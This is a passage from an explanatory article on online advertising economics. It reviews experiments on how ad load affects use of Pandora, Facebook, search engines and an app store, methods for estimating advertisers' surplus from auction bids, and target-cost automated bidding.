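| 4 × 1.5 (control) | 3.63 | 100.0 |
| 3 × 2 | 3.74 | 99.8 |
| 6 × 2 | 5.02 | 97.1 |

The total number of ads mattered much more than how Pandora arranged them, though listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks. Across all the groups, a straight line fits the results well:

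hours listened = 107.6 − 2.08 × ads per hour

One more ad per hour therefore reduced listening by about 2.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.3 per cent.

The researchers calculated this from each group's average number of ads, because the number an individual hears also depends on how that person listens. Advertisers limited how often one person could hear the same ad, so heavy listeners tended to run out of eligible ads. In ordinary data, this makes it look as if hearing fewer ads causes people to listen more. When the researchers ignored the experiment and applied standard statistical methods to the control group, they estimated that each extra ad reduced listening by between 3.5 and 11.5 per cent. Adding controls for age, location and past listening made the estimate worse.

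The effect of more ads on listening grew for 12 to 15 months before more or less levelling off. A 1 per cent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent at the start and about 0.07 per cent by the end. A test of a month or two would have measured about a third of the harm.

Even a long test can miss most of the harm if it measures only the length of visits. Only 18 per cent of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42 per cent came from people using it on fewer days, and 40 per cent from people who didn't use it at all in the final month. Goli and colleagues suggest that something outside the app, such as a commute, often determines how long people listen once they have started.

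The losses were still small compared with the extra ads. The group with the most ads heard 84 per cent more of them per hour than the group with the fewest and listened about 4.5 per cent less, so it heard roughly 75 per cent more ads in total. If advertisers had paid the same for each ad, the heaviest schedule would have earned Pandora far more money even in the twenty-first month, though they might well have paid less if Pandora had tried to sell so many more ads to everyone. A company can therefore measure the long-term harm to its users correctly and still find that showing more ads is profitable.

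People who heard more ads were also more likely to buy the ad-free version, then $4.99 a month. The study's total for listening hours includes these subscribers, so someone who paid to avoid the ads counts as having stayed. A later Pandora experiment changed the ad load of more than seven million users over 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year to do so. A company that stopped the experiment after six months would have measured nearly all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

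The first experiment's two main figures, the 2.1 per cent and the threefold growth, may be too low for people who listen only on their phones. Pandora changed the ads only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80 per cent of listening, so anyone who used the website heard the usual number of ads there, whichever group they were in.

### Facebook users who never see ads

Facebook has run a much longer experiment. Since 2013 it has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5 per cent of its users, starting from the day they sign up. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used this group to compare how much Facebook was worth to users with and without ads.

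In spring 2022 they surveyed 39,717 ordinary users and 13,449 users without ads in 13 countries. Each person received one offer of between $5 and $100, or the local equivalent, to give up Facebook for a month. The researchers then picked 2 per cent of the respondents at random and made the offer real, so people had a reason to answer honestly. From the share who accepted at each price, the researchers estimated the amount at which half would accept:

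| | Without ads | With ads |
|---|---|---|
| Median value of a month of Facebook | $31.95 | $31.04 |
| Time spent on Facebook (no-ads group = 100) | 100 | 90.6 |

The difference in value of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25, so the ads may not lower Facebook's value to the median user at all, or may lower it by almost a tenth.

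The 9.4 per cent difference in time spent is far too large to be chance. If we judged ads by time spent, as at Pandora, we would conclude that they do a lot of harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest instead that people spend less time on Facebook because they click on ads and go to other websites. This is plausible, and it wouldn't apply to someone listening to an audio ad in the car. But the experiment doesn't distinguish people who left to visit a shop from those who left because they were fed up.

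The survey also included only people who had used Facebook in the past month, which could hide some of the harm from ads. If ads drive away the people who value Facebook least, the survey includes such people only in the group without ads. The two groups could then report similar valuations even if ads had made Facebook less valuable to everyone. Pandora's main result avoids this problem because it counts listeners who left as listening for zero hours.

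A median can also miss strong feelings in a minority. If a tenth of users hated the ads but still valued Facebook at well over $32, the median would hardly move. Much of what people value about Facebook is probably contact with friends, which is the same in both groups. The experiment also compares almost no ads with the normal number, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ads. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, when they did the research. Meta would have found it awkward to publish evidence that removing ads clearly benefits users, so the large sample and the stated confidence interval matter more than the conclusion that ads do little harm.

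### When more search ads help

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed a two-month experiment on 3.3 million users of a widely used American search engine. One group saw the usual ads. For the other group, the search engine moved some of the weaker ads from above or among the unpaid results to a side column. The data cover five months of 2017, with the experiment in the middle, according to Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*.

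The group with the usual ads saw 20 per cent more ads in the main column. It made 2.5 per cent more searches and clicked on 4.2 per cent more ads and 0.8 per cent fewer unpaid results. The search engine earned an estimated 4 to 15 per cent more from this group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these users as having expressed higher satisfaction, but the main evidence is how much they used the search engine, not what they said about it. More searches can also be a bad sign, as when a bug at Bing made people search repeatedly to find what they wanted. Sahni and Zhang have several reasons to think that this increase did not come from failed searches. The users came back for more separate sessions, which is the measure that Bing's researchers recommended. The increase in searches began at least a day after the increase in ad clicks, as you would expect if people returned because they had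 found something useful. It also continued after the experiment, when both groups saw the same number of ads again, which is the same kind of comparison as Google's post-period. The increase was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine, who presumably knew how to switch.

The researchers' explanation is that ads can fill gaps in the unpaid results. A search engine ranks a website partly by how many other sites link to it, so a good new business can be hard to find until other sites link to it. Buying an ad lets it appear immediately. The group with more ads made 10 per cent more visits to the newest tenth of websites. The effect on searches was also larger where the unpaid results were repetitive or had attracted few clicks, and in states where more businesses had recently set up websites.

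A much larger change in ad load had the opposite effect. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied an Android app store in an Asian country that normally showed one ad above its search results. In a 66-day experiment with more than five million people, the store showed fixed groups of users between one and six ads. With six ads instead of one, revenue per user rose by 43 per cent, but people installed up to 5 per cent fewer apps through search, and daily engagement fell by up to 2.2 per cent. Among people who saw at least four ads, engagement kept getting worse.

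Searches per user rose by up to 3 per cent in this experiment, slightly more than in Sahni and Zhang's. The rise was probably a bad sign here, because people also installed less. A team that saw only the number of searches could not have told the two cases apart.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments changed very different numbers of ads and measured different things:

| Platform | Change in ads | Duration | Change in use |
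|---|---|---|---|
| American search engine | 0.83 to 1 main-column ad per page, on average | 2 months | Searches +2.5% |
| Android app store | 1 to 6 ads per search | 66 days | Daily engagement down by up to 2.2% |
| Pandora | 2.7 to 5.0 ads per hour | 21 months | Hours −4.5% |
| Facebook | Almost none to the normal number | Since sign-up, from 2013 | Time −9.4% |

The number of ads people already saw could explain much of the disagreement between the two search experiments. The first ad on a page may be a useful result that the engine had ranked too low, while the sixth is more likely to be something the user has to scroll past. Sahni and Zhang tested a small change near one ad per page, so their result is weak evidence for adding a fifth ad.

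The effect of extra ads also depends on the search. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan divided the app store's most important queries into three groups by how often people installed the advertised app. Extra ads brought in a lot of money in the group with the highest install rate and no additional revenue in the group with the lowest, but they reduced total installs in all three. The researchers then had software use recent results to choose the number of ads for each query. Over 22 days and 22 million users, this earned as much as always showing five ads, with about 3 per cent more installs. Twenty-two days is too short to show whether people learned to ignore the ads or went elsewhere, but the system also keeps 10 per cent of users on fixed numbers of ads, and a company could find out by leaving those groups in place for a year.

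Pandora found harm at every level of advertising it tried. This is not surprising, because an audio ad interrupts a song the listener was enjoying, whereas a search ad can answer a question the user has just asked. But the type of ad is not the only difference between the services, since it is also easier to switch to another music app than to leave Facebook.

An experiment on Gwern's personal essay website suggests how much people may react to ads when they have plenty of alternatives. In 2017, Gwern turned the site's banner ads on and off at random in two-day blocks over 288 days. About 60 per cent of visitors blocked the ads, but if everyone had seen them, the estimated loss was 14 per cent of traffic. The whole site switched at once, so the estimate includes people who never came because nobody shared a link with them. Tests that assign individual users to groups mostly miss this kind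 of loss, since a reader who stops sharing links can reduce traffic in both groups.

None of these figures is a general estimate of how many users one more ad would drive away. A dominant search engine should expect to lose fewer users than a small website would.

### When a short test is enough

Still, short tests usually point in the right direction. The experts at the workshop agreed that an effect seldom switches between good and bad when a test runs longer. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The best available predictor of a long-run effect is often the short-run effect on the same measure. For example, the effect on daily users after a week can be used to predict the effect after six months.

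The exceptions are concentrated in the kinds of change that matter most for an ad auction. The experts singled out content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its quality signals, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

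The bug at Bing didn't show whether bad results eventually drive people away. In a separate experiment, Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Ads also take an unusually long time to have their full effect. In several Google experiments with mobile ads, the learned effect was still growing after many weeks. At Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

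Companies try to predict long-run outcomes better by combining several short-run measures, much as Google combined relevance and landing-page quality. The prediction is sound only if the change affects the long-run outcome entirely through those measures. That condition fails if an ad annoys people in a way that none of the measures captures. A permanent change also keeps affecting users long after the short test has ended.

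A prediction can also fail because a team starts to optimize for the metric it is based on. Suppose that in past experiments, people who were active after seven days were also more likely to be active after sixty. A team could send everyone a notification on the seventh day, which would increase activity that day but not on the sixtieth. Similarly, a team running an ad auction could choose ads that a particular judge scores as relevant, but ad blindness might not fall as it did in the past.

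The weights in the prediction are also hard to estimate. If a company estimates them from ordinary data, they will partly reflect the fact that people with more free time use everything more, both now and next year. Past experiments are a better source, but a company that uses only experiments needs at least as many long ones as it has measures, and most companies have too few.

Even then, chance can create a false connection between the short-run and long-run measures. If one group has more enthusiastic users, it will score higher on both, even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves and measure the short-run effect in one and the long-run effect in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are then unrelated, while the true effect is the same in both.

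No statistical method can fully make up for the data lost when a company ends an experiment early. Teams usually stop a test when the first results look terrible, so they have many long records of changes that seemed fine and very few of changes that did obvious damage. A model trained on those records has the least evidence about harmful changes, which are the most important to detect.

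## Advertiser surplus estimated from bids and prices

A company can keep some users on one version of its ad system for months, but it can't easily do the same with advertisers. Engineers therefore use auction data to estimate how a change affects advertisers. They know how many clicks each advertiser got and what it paid, but not what the clicks were worth to it. Bids in a GSP auction tend to understate that value, so economists infer it by assuming that the advertiser bid rationally.

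### A lower bound from a cheaper alternative

Suppose an advertiser pays $100 for 100 clicks, and a lower bid would have brought 94 clicks for $88. The higher bid brings 6 more clicks for an extra $12, or $2 each. If the advertiser is bidding rationally, a click must be worth at least $2 to it. The 100 clicks are then worth at least $200, so the advertiser's surplus is at least $100.

Varian derives this bound for any pair of choices. Let v be the value of a click, x the number of clicks the advertiser gets at cost c, and x′ the smaller number it could have had at cost c′. If the advertiser is at least as well off with its current choice, then

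v × x − c ≥ v × x′ − c′

v × (x − x′) ≥ c − c′

v ≥ (c − c′) ÷ (x − x′)

The bound of $2 is twice the average price of $1 because a higher bid also raises the price of the clicks that the advertiser would have had anyway. In the example, $6 of the extra $12 pays for the six new clicks, and the other $6 comes from the higher price of the other 94.

A more expensive alternative gives an upper bound on the value of a click in the same way. If a higher bid would have brought 104 clicks for $112, the advertiser has turned down four extra clicks at $3 each, so a click is worth at most $3 to it. The more steeply the cost of each extra click rises, the further apart the two bounds are.

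The lower bound requires the advertiser's current bid to be at least as good as the one alternative, but not to be the best possible bid.

Varian, who was at both Google and Berkeley, applied this to a proprietary sample of ad auctions. He halved each advertiser's bid, used the auction rules to find the ad's new position and price, and predicted how many clicks it would get there. The prediction treats clicks as an effect of the ad multiplied by an effect of the position. If ads typically get 20 per cent more clicks in position 3 than in position 4, for example, an ad with 100 clicks in position 4 would get 120 in position 3. Halving the bid reduced costs by only 12 per cent on average. A much smaller cut would have changed clicks and cost so little that their ratio would have been very noisy.

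Varian found that the clicks were worth 2 to 2.3 times what advertisers spent on them, so advertisers kept $1 to $1.30 of surplus for every dollar they paid. Bids were only 25 to 30 per cent higher than prices on average, so treating bids as values would have put the surplus at 25 to 30 cents per dollar, less than a third of his estimate. Surplus also tended to be lower on pages with every ad slot filled, because advertisers had to compete harder for a place.

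These figures are from 2009, and Varian gives neither the sample size nor a margin of error. The method is also sensitive to the click prediction: in the example, an error of about 1 per cent in the predicted clicks changes the estimated surplus by 15 to 21 per cent. If the lower bid would have brought 93 or 95 clicks instead of 94, at the same price per click, the minimum surplus would be $85 or $121 instead of $100.

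### Estimating the value of a click from randomised scores

If the alternative is only a tiny change in the bid, the lower and upper bounds meet, and the result is an estimate of the value instead of a range. Bottou and colleagues start from their formula for surplus, V × Y − Z (value per click × expected clicks − expected payment). At the best bid, b, a slightly higher bid would add exactly as much value as cost:

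V × ∂Y/∂b = ∂Z/∂b

V = (∂Z/∂b) ÷ (∂Y/∂b)

The value of a click is therefore the change in cost divided by the change in clicks. (Bottou and colleagues print the inverse, but their equilibrium condition implies this ratio, and only this ratio is in dollars per click.) If bidding 5 cents more would increase an advertiser's clicks from 100 to 101 and its cost from $150 to $152.50, a click is worth $2.50 to it. Its 100 clicks are then worth $250 and cost $150, so its surplus is $100.

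Bidding 5 cents more usually changes nothing on a single page, but over thousands of pages with different competitors, it wins a slightly better position on a few. To measure that effect, the publisher needs to see results at different bids, and most advertisers rarely change theirs. The publisher can't add random amounts to the bids, because some advertisers would then pay more than they had agreed to.

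Bottou and colleagues solve this problem by randomising the estimated click probabilities instead. Multiplying either the bid or the click probability by 1.2 gives the same rank-score, so the two changes produce the same page and differ only in price.

Suppose ad A bids $2 and has a click probability of 0.10, which gives it a score of 0.20. Its strongest competitor has a score of 0.22, so A loses. A random multiplier of 1.2 would raise A's score to 0.24, and A would win. An advertiser that had bid $2.40 would pay 0.22 ÷ 0.10, or $2.20 per click, which is more than A's $2 bid. But if the engine applies the multiplier to the click probability, the price is 0.22 ÷ 0.12, or about $1.83. The engine charges A $1.83 and records $2.20 as the price for a $2.40 bid.

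Engineers can reweight many such pages, as in the experiment with random reserve prices, to estimate how clicks and costs would change with the bid. Unlike Varian's method, this doesn't need a model to predict how many clicks an ad would get in another position.

### Predicting how advertisers change their bids

Once engineers have estimated the values, they can also predict how advertisers will respond to a small change in the auction. Let M be what an advertiser gains from raising its bid slightly:

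M = V × ∂Y/∂b − ∂Z/∂b

At the best bid, M is zero. A higher reserve price or a different scoring rule changes M, so the advertiser adjusts its bid until M is zero again:

change in bid = −(change in M caused by the intervention) ÷ (change in M per cent added to the bid)

Suppose a new reserve lowers M by 0.3, and each cent added to the bid lowers it by 0.1. The advertiser then cuts its bid by 3 cents. With many advertisers, each one's bid affects what the others gain from raising theirs, so engineers have to solve all the equations together. They can then add the effect of the new bids to the immediate effect of the intervention:

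change in revenue = change with bids fixed + sum of (change in each bid × revenue effect of that bid)

For example, a slightly higher reserve price might add $100 a day in revenue if no advertiser changed its bid. If one advertiser then cuts its bid by 3 cents, and each cent lowers revenue by $20 a day, the publisher loses $60 of that gain. If another advertiser raises its bid by a cent and this adds $10, the net gain is $50 a day, half of what a short test would show. The same calculation works for clicks or surplus.

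This would partly remove the isolation assumption, since it allows advertisers to react. But it is much harder than estimating values, because engineers have to measure how the intervention changes the effect of a bid, which is a small, noisy second-order effect. The method also covers only small interventions. It doesn't work for advertisers that can't find any bid with a satisfactory return, because what they do next depends on things outside the model. Bottou and colleagues report no estimates from it, and say the wider programme, which would also include users' reactions, is not yet "fully realized".

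### Microsoft's auctions without added randomness

Bottou and colleagues built on *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions* (Athey and Nekipelov, 2011), which didn't need an experiment because it used variation already present in Microsoft's auctions. Click predictions changed from one search to the next, and so did the set of competitors, as advertisers paused their campaigns, ran short of budget or targeted particular users. The same bid could therefore put an ad in several positions.

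They studied two of the highest-earning search phrases on Microsoft's platform, which together had more than 75,000 searches a week. For each ad, they repeatedly drew a set of competitors and click predictions from the data and calculated the ad's position and price at slightly higher and slightly lower bids. They averaged the results to get the change in clicks and the change in cost, then divided the change in cost by the change in clicks to estimate the value of a click.

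Older models assumed that advertisers chose a new bid for every search and knew exactly what competition they faced. For each search, these models give a range of values per click that would explain the advertiser's bid. If the models were right and the value of a click was stable, the ranges for the same ad should overlap. Athey and Nekipelov found no ad whose ranges all overlapped over the full week. Even within two hours, the ranges overlapped for only 5 per cent of ads. Their own model, in which an advertiser sets one bid for many auctions with uncertain conditions, is closer to how advertisers bid.

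They summarise the results in two ways that seem to conflict. According to the abstract, a click was worth two to three times its price, but according to the conclusion it was typically worth 33 to 100 per cent more than its price. The difference seems to come largely from the choice of average:

| | Phrase 1 | Phrase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value above price, median ad | 48% | 59% |
| Value above price, average ad | 79% | 80% |
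| Total value ÷ total revenue | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The last row, calculated from their predictions of value and revenue per search, gives more weight to ads that get a lot of clicks. On the first phrase, two advertisers with high values dominated the top two positions. One of them had an unusually high estimated value, so the ratio of 3.2 may depend heavily on that one estimate. The ratio of 2.0 for the other phrase is close to what Varian found with a different method and sample.

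As a check, Athey and Nekipelov used one week's estimates to predict the next week's revenue, and their predictions were better than the older models' on both phrases. This is a fairly easy test, since the advertisers and their bids hardly changed between the two weeks. It doesn't show that the model can predict what happens when the auction itself changes.

Relying on natural variation also requires assuming that changes in the click predictions are unrelated to which competitors appear. This assumption could fail if, for example, both depend on the time of day. Randomised scores avoid the problem.

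The data also left out eligible ads that didn't appear on the page. Athey and Nekipelov (2010) warned that this would make competition for the lowest positions look too weak and the values of the advertisers there look too high. By the 2011 version of the paper, they had checked and found the bias negligible.

### Yahoo's advertisers seem to bid almost their full value

Kim and Pal (2024), in *Nonparametric estimation of sponsored search auctions and impact of Ad quality*, got a very different result from Yahoo data for February 2008. They estimated how far each bid fell below the value of a click, as a percentage of that value. Yahoo had masked the product categories, so the names are Kim and Pal's best guesses:

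| Category | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruises | 0.8% | 13% | 29% |
| Car insurance | 0.01% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Laptops | 0.2% | 5% | 40% |
| Cable TV | 0.07% | 2% | 23% |
| Collectible coins | 0.6% | 20% | 51% |

In every category, the median bid was within 1 per cent of the estimated value. Varian's averages imply that bids were roughly 35 to 45 per cent below value, and Athey and Nekipelov estimated that they were 16 to 34 per cent below value for most positions.

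Part of the explanation may be that Kim and Pal's median gives a small advertiser near the bottom of the page the same weight as a large one at the top. The large gaps are among advertisers with high values and high click probabilities, who get more of the clicks. Kim and Pal's assumption about competition probably matters too. The Yahoo data are daily totals, which don't show which ads appeared together. Kim and Pal therefore took the largest number of advertisers for any one keyword on any one day, which was 403 for car insurance, and assumed that every auction in the category had that many potential bidders. In their model, advertisers bid closer to their full value when they have more competitors. If most auctions had far fewer than 403 bidders, the true gaps were larger than the table's estimates.

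An advertiser can bid close to its value for a click and still have a surplus. For example, an advertiser that values a click at $5, bids $4.99 and pays $2 has a surplus of $3 per click.

### Comparing surplus before and after a change

To judge an intervention, engineers can estimate each advertiser's value per click under the old auction, keep it fixed, and compare clicks and payments in the two halves of an A/B test. If the halves have equal traffic, then

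change in surplus = V × (new clicks − old clicks) − (new payments − old payments)

An advertiser that values a click at $2 and pays $100 for 100 clicks has a surplus of $100. Under a new version with a higher reserve price, it gets 98 clicks for $115, so its surplus falls to $196 − $115, or $81.

Estimating the value again from the new version would be a mistake, because the advertiser chose its bid for the old auction and hasn't yet had time to adjust, so its bid gives no new information about what a click is worth. Suppose that half the bid would now bring 92 clicks for $97. The advertiser would seem to be paying an extra $18 for 6 clicks, which would imply that a click is worth at least $3. Its 98 clicks would then be worth $294 and its surplus would be $179, so a price increase would appear to have made the advertiser much better off, even though its business hasn't changed.

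Estimates of the change in surplus can be much more reliable than estimates of its level. In the example, the advertiser pays $15 more and loses two clicks. Its surplus falls by $19 if a click is worth $2 and by $21 if a click is worth $3, even though its original surplus would be $100 in the first case and $200 in the second. The easiest intervention to measure is one that changes only prices, such as a reserve price that only transfers money from advertisers to the publisher. The loss of surplus is then the extra payment, and engineers don't need to know the value of a click.

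The value of a click matters much more when an intervention changes the number of clicks. Suppose a new ad slot brings an advertiser 10 more clicks for $18. The advertiser gains if a click is worth more than $1.80 and loses if it is worth less. A lower bound on the value, such as Varian's, gives a conservative estimate because it can only understate the gain. But if the intervention removes clicks, as a higher reserve usually does, the same bound understates the loss, so a team that wants to protect advertisers should use an upper bound.

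The comparison so far assumes that bids stay the same. To estimate what happens after advertisers have adjusted, researchers keep the values fixed and calculate new bids for the new auction. Athey and Nekipelov used this approach to compare the GSP with a Vickrey auction, in which each advertiser pays for the harm its presence does to the others and does best by bidding its full value. Their predictions imply the following effects of a switch:

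| | Phrase 1 | Phrase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | +2.4% | +0.6% |
| Microsoft's revenue | +3.4% | −10.6% |
| Advertiser surplus | +1.9% | +11.4% |

On the first phrase, both advertisers and Microsoft gain, because the Vickrey auction more often gives the best positions to the ads with the most valuable clicks. On the second, most of the advertisers' gain is revenue that Microsoft loses. A team that looked only at revenue would judge the change good for the first phrase and bad for the second, although advertisers would benefit on both.

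Kim and Pal simulated squashing in the same way, choosing for each category the exponent that earned Yahoo the most:

| Category | Exponent | Revenue | Advertiser surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruises | 0.6 | +10.7% | −13.5% |
| Car insurance | 0.4 | +16.8% | −25.4% |
| Laptops | 0.4 | +19.7% | −27.6% |
| Cable TV | 0.5 | +8.5% | −18.4% |
| Collectible coins | 0.3 | +24.3% | −28.3% |

In these simulations, advertisers can change their bids but cannot leave. An advertiser that has lost a quarter of its surplus might well take its budget elsewhere, and Yahoo would then earn less than the table shows. The figures also depend on Kim and Pal's assumption about the number of competitors.

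### Do advertisers choose their bids well?

All these estimates assume that advertisers know roughly what each bid would bring them and choose accordingly. Bottou and colleagues think this is reasonable for the most active advertisers, who have probably tried small changes and kept what worked. Less active advertisers may leave a bid alone for a long time and then change it abruptly when their returns shift.

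Sodomka, Lahaie and Hillard (2013), in *A Predictive Model for Advertiser Value-Per-Click in Sponsored Search*, studied 100 Yahoo accounts over a month in 2010, favouring those with many clicks. The average account had about 1,450 keywords, and bids on any one keyword hardly varied over the month. Bids also tended to be similar within an ad group, a set of keywords that share the same ads. Many advertisers seem to set one bid for the whole group and leave it unchanged. If a group contains "cheap laptop" and "business laptop", a shared bid may reflect the average value of the two, and an analyst who estimates each keyword's value separately would then get both wrong.

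Even a small mistake by the advertiser can make a big difference. In the first example, the advertiser's choice implied that a click was worth at least $2. Suppose instead that it could be making up to $3 less than it would with the lower bid, without noticing. The bound becomes

v ≥ (c − c′ − 3) ÷ (x − x′) = (12 − 3) ÷ 6 = $1.50

The minimum surplus drops from $100 to $50. If the advertiser could be missing out on $6, the minimum surplus is zero. An advertiser that spends $100 could easily overlook a few dollars of lost profit, particularly if its sales vary from week to week.

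*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, assumes that advertisers learn from experience, which is a weaker assumption than that they have already found their best bids. Over time, an advertiser that learns should do about as well as it would have done with the best single bid. Economists call the profit lost relative to that bid "regret". For each possible value of a click, the analyst calculates how much regret the advertiser's actual bids would imply, and treats values with low regret as more plausible. The result can be a range of values, which reflects the uncertainty better than a precise estimate that depends on perfect bidding.

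Real auctions can't show whether such estimates are accurate, because only the advertiser knows the true value of a click. Nisan and Noti had people play a simulated series of ad auctions and compared the estimates with the players' true values in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016). They concluded that the weaker assumption was good enough for the task, but found that the errors depended systematically on the type of player. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) reports further tests on a game of 1,500 auctions, with possible values from 1 to 60. One of its measures of success is how many estimates fall within 6 of the true value, a wide margin for detecting a small change in surplus.

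*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) starts with invented values for advertisers, simulates how software that learns from experience would bid, and then tries to recover the values from the bids. This is a useful test of the calculations, but it can't show that real advertisers learn the same way.

Evidence from real bids also favours the weaker assumption. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, predicted advertisers' bids on Bing more accurately by modelling advertisers as learners than by assuming they always respond perfectly to the competition. The learning models also did much better than standard machine learning when conditions differed between the fitting and test data, as they would under a new auction rule. Predictions improved again when the model allowed some advertisers to value being seen as well as clicks. If an advertiser pays partly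 for visibility, the usual method attributes its whole bid to clicks and overstates what they are worth. Software that bids towards a target set by the advertiser further weakens the link between bid and value.

Some advertisers also use bids suggested by the search engine or managed by outside firms. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, a 2017 study, estimates advertisers' values and then examines whether following the platform's suggestions would have reduced their regret. It also reports that many advertisers in its data were active only briefly. Bids from an advertiser that has just started, or that accepts whatever the platform suggests, reveal little about what a click is worth to that advertiser.

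### When the value of a click changes

Keeping advertisers' values per click fixed makes sense if the intervention doesn't change the kind of clicks they get. A florist's clicks are worth more before Valentine's Day, but this affects both halves of a test equally. If the intervention leads different people to click, the comparison fails because their clicks may be worth more or less to the advertiser.

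Suppose the search engine starts to match keywords more loosely, and an advertiser that values its usual clicks at $2 gets 20 more clicks at $1 each. If the new clicks are also valued at $2, the advertiser's estimated surplus rises by $20. But if the new visitors are less interested in what it sells and their clicks are worth only 50 cents each, its actual surplus falls by $10. The advertiser may need weeks to notice this in its sales and lower its bid. Until then, an estimate based on the bid will have the wrong sign.

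For such interventions, engineers need evidence of what happens after the click, such as sales. If a new click leads to a quarter as many sales on average as an old one, a quarter of the old value per click is a better starting point.

The estimates also depend on what the advertiser believes. A shop might pay for clicks from people who would have clicked on its unpaid result anyway. If it counts all the resulting sales as a benefit of the ad, it will bid too much, and the estimated surplus will be too high. (Varian points out an error in the other direction, if the aim is to measure everything advertisers get from a search engine: his figures leave out the value of the unpaid clicks.)

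### Advertisers that the estimates miss

If an advertiser bids so little that its ad never appears, there is no data from which to estimate its value. Estimating value is almost as difficult for ads that appear only occasionally. Varian's method depends on differences of about 6 per cent, but for an ad with ten clicks a month, a single click changes the total by 10 per cent.

Together, these ads matter too much to ignore. In about 70 of the 100 accounts Sodomka and colleagues studied, the smallest 80 per cent of ad groups in each account brought in at least a fifth of both the clicks and the revenue. Bottou and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar advertisers. Sodomka and colleagues pool data within an account, so the estimate for a keyword with few clicks also uses data from the rest of its group and campaign. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it makes unusual advertisers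 look more typical than they are.

Very high bids cause the opposite problem. Some advertisers bid far more than a click is worth to secure the top position, relying on the second-price rule to keep the cost reasonable. A slightly higher or lower bid changes neither their clicks nor their costs, so the formula for the value of a click becomes zero divided by zero. In the Yahoo data, five advertisers bid $999.99, about 80 times the 99th percentile of bids. Kim and Pal treated these bids as outliers and restricted their analysis to February partly to avoid them. Excluding such bids is reasonable when studying a typical advertiser, but an advertiser that is always at the top may have a large share of the total surplus.

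When an advertiser bids so high that it always wins, Bottou and colleagues suggest capping its bid at a level where it sometimes loses. The advertiser's response at the cap gives a lower bound on its value. Even without a cap, engineers can measure how much the advertiser loses from a pure price increase, because its clicks don't change.

Companies that never enter the auction don't appear in the data. A lower reserve price might bring in small shops that couldn't previously afford to advertise, and their gain would be a benefit of the change. The predicted bid response omits this gain because it covers only advertisers that are already active.

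Advertisers that leave can distort the comparison too. Suppose two advertisers have surpluses of $100 and $10, and a price increase reduces these to $80 and −$10, so the second advertiser leaves. The average surplus per active advertiser rises from $55 to $80, though both are worse off. A team should include every advertiser that was active before the change and count those that leave as having zero surplus.

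### A higher total can hide many losers

Total surplus is mostly about large advertisers. Among the Yahoo accounts that Sodomka and colleagues sampled from, the top 10 per cent received more than 80 per cent of the clicks. An intervention that helps them can raise the total while harming nearly everyone else:

| | Value per click | Clicks | Payments | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large advertiser | $3.00 | 1,000 → 1,100 | $1,500 → $1,650 | $1,500 → $1,650 |
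| Each of ten small advertisers | $1.50 | 20 → 16 | $20 → $20 | $10 → $4 |
| All eleven | | 1,200 → 1,260 | $1,700 → $1,850 | $1,600 → $1,690 |

Clicks, revenue and surplus all rise by 5 per cent or more, but ten of the eleven advertisers lose 60 per cent of their surplus. If those ten each have fixed costs of $5, they now lose money by advertising. Once they leave, the large advertiser faces less competition and may pay much less per click, so the publisher could lose far more than the $200 the small advertisers were paying.

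A team can catch this by also reporting the median change and the share of advertisers that lose more than, say, a fifth of their surplus. Varian notes that his calculation also works for groups of advertisers, such as those in one industry or country. The team should choose the groups before the test, because estimates for individual advertisers are noisy. If engineers search the results for the biggest losers, they will mostly find advertisers that had an unlucky week.

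## Advertiser results under automated bidding and shared budgets

Many advertisers now give software a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of $20 each, and the software chooses their bid in every auction. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, reports strong adoption of these tools. The company that runs the auction often owns them. Automated bidding makes it much harder to estimate an advertiser's surplus from its bids, because the software's bidding rule may not maximise the advertiser's profit.

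### Bidding towards a target cost

Under a common rule, the advertiser sets a target cost per conversion, T. For each auction j, the software predicts the probability of a conversion, qⱼ, and would pay a price pⱼ if it won. It then chooses which auctions to win:

maximise the sum of qⱼ

subject to: sum of pⱼ ≤ T × sum of qⱼ

Both sums cover only the auctions it wins. The limit applies to the average, so cheap conversions can make up for expensive ones. Suppose a shop sets a target of $20 per sale, and the software can bid at two levels:

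| Bids | Sales | Cost | Average cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | $1,500 | $15 |
| High | 130 | $2,600 | $20 |

The software bids high because that brings more sales and still meets the target. The extra 30 sales cost $1,100, or about $37 each. If a sale earns the shop $30 before advertising costs, its profit falls from $1,500 to $1,300.

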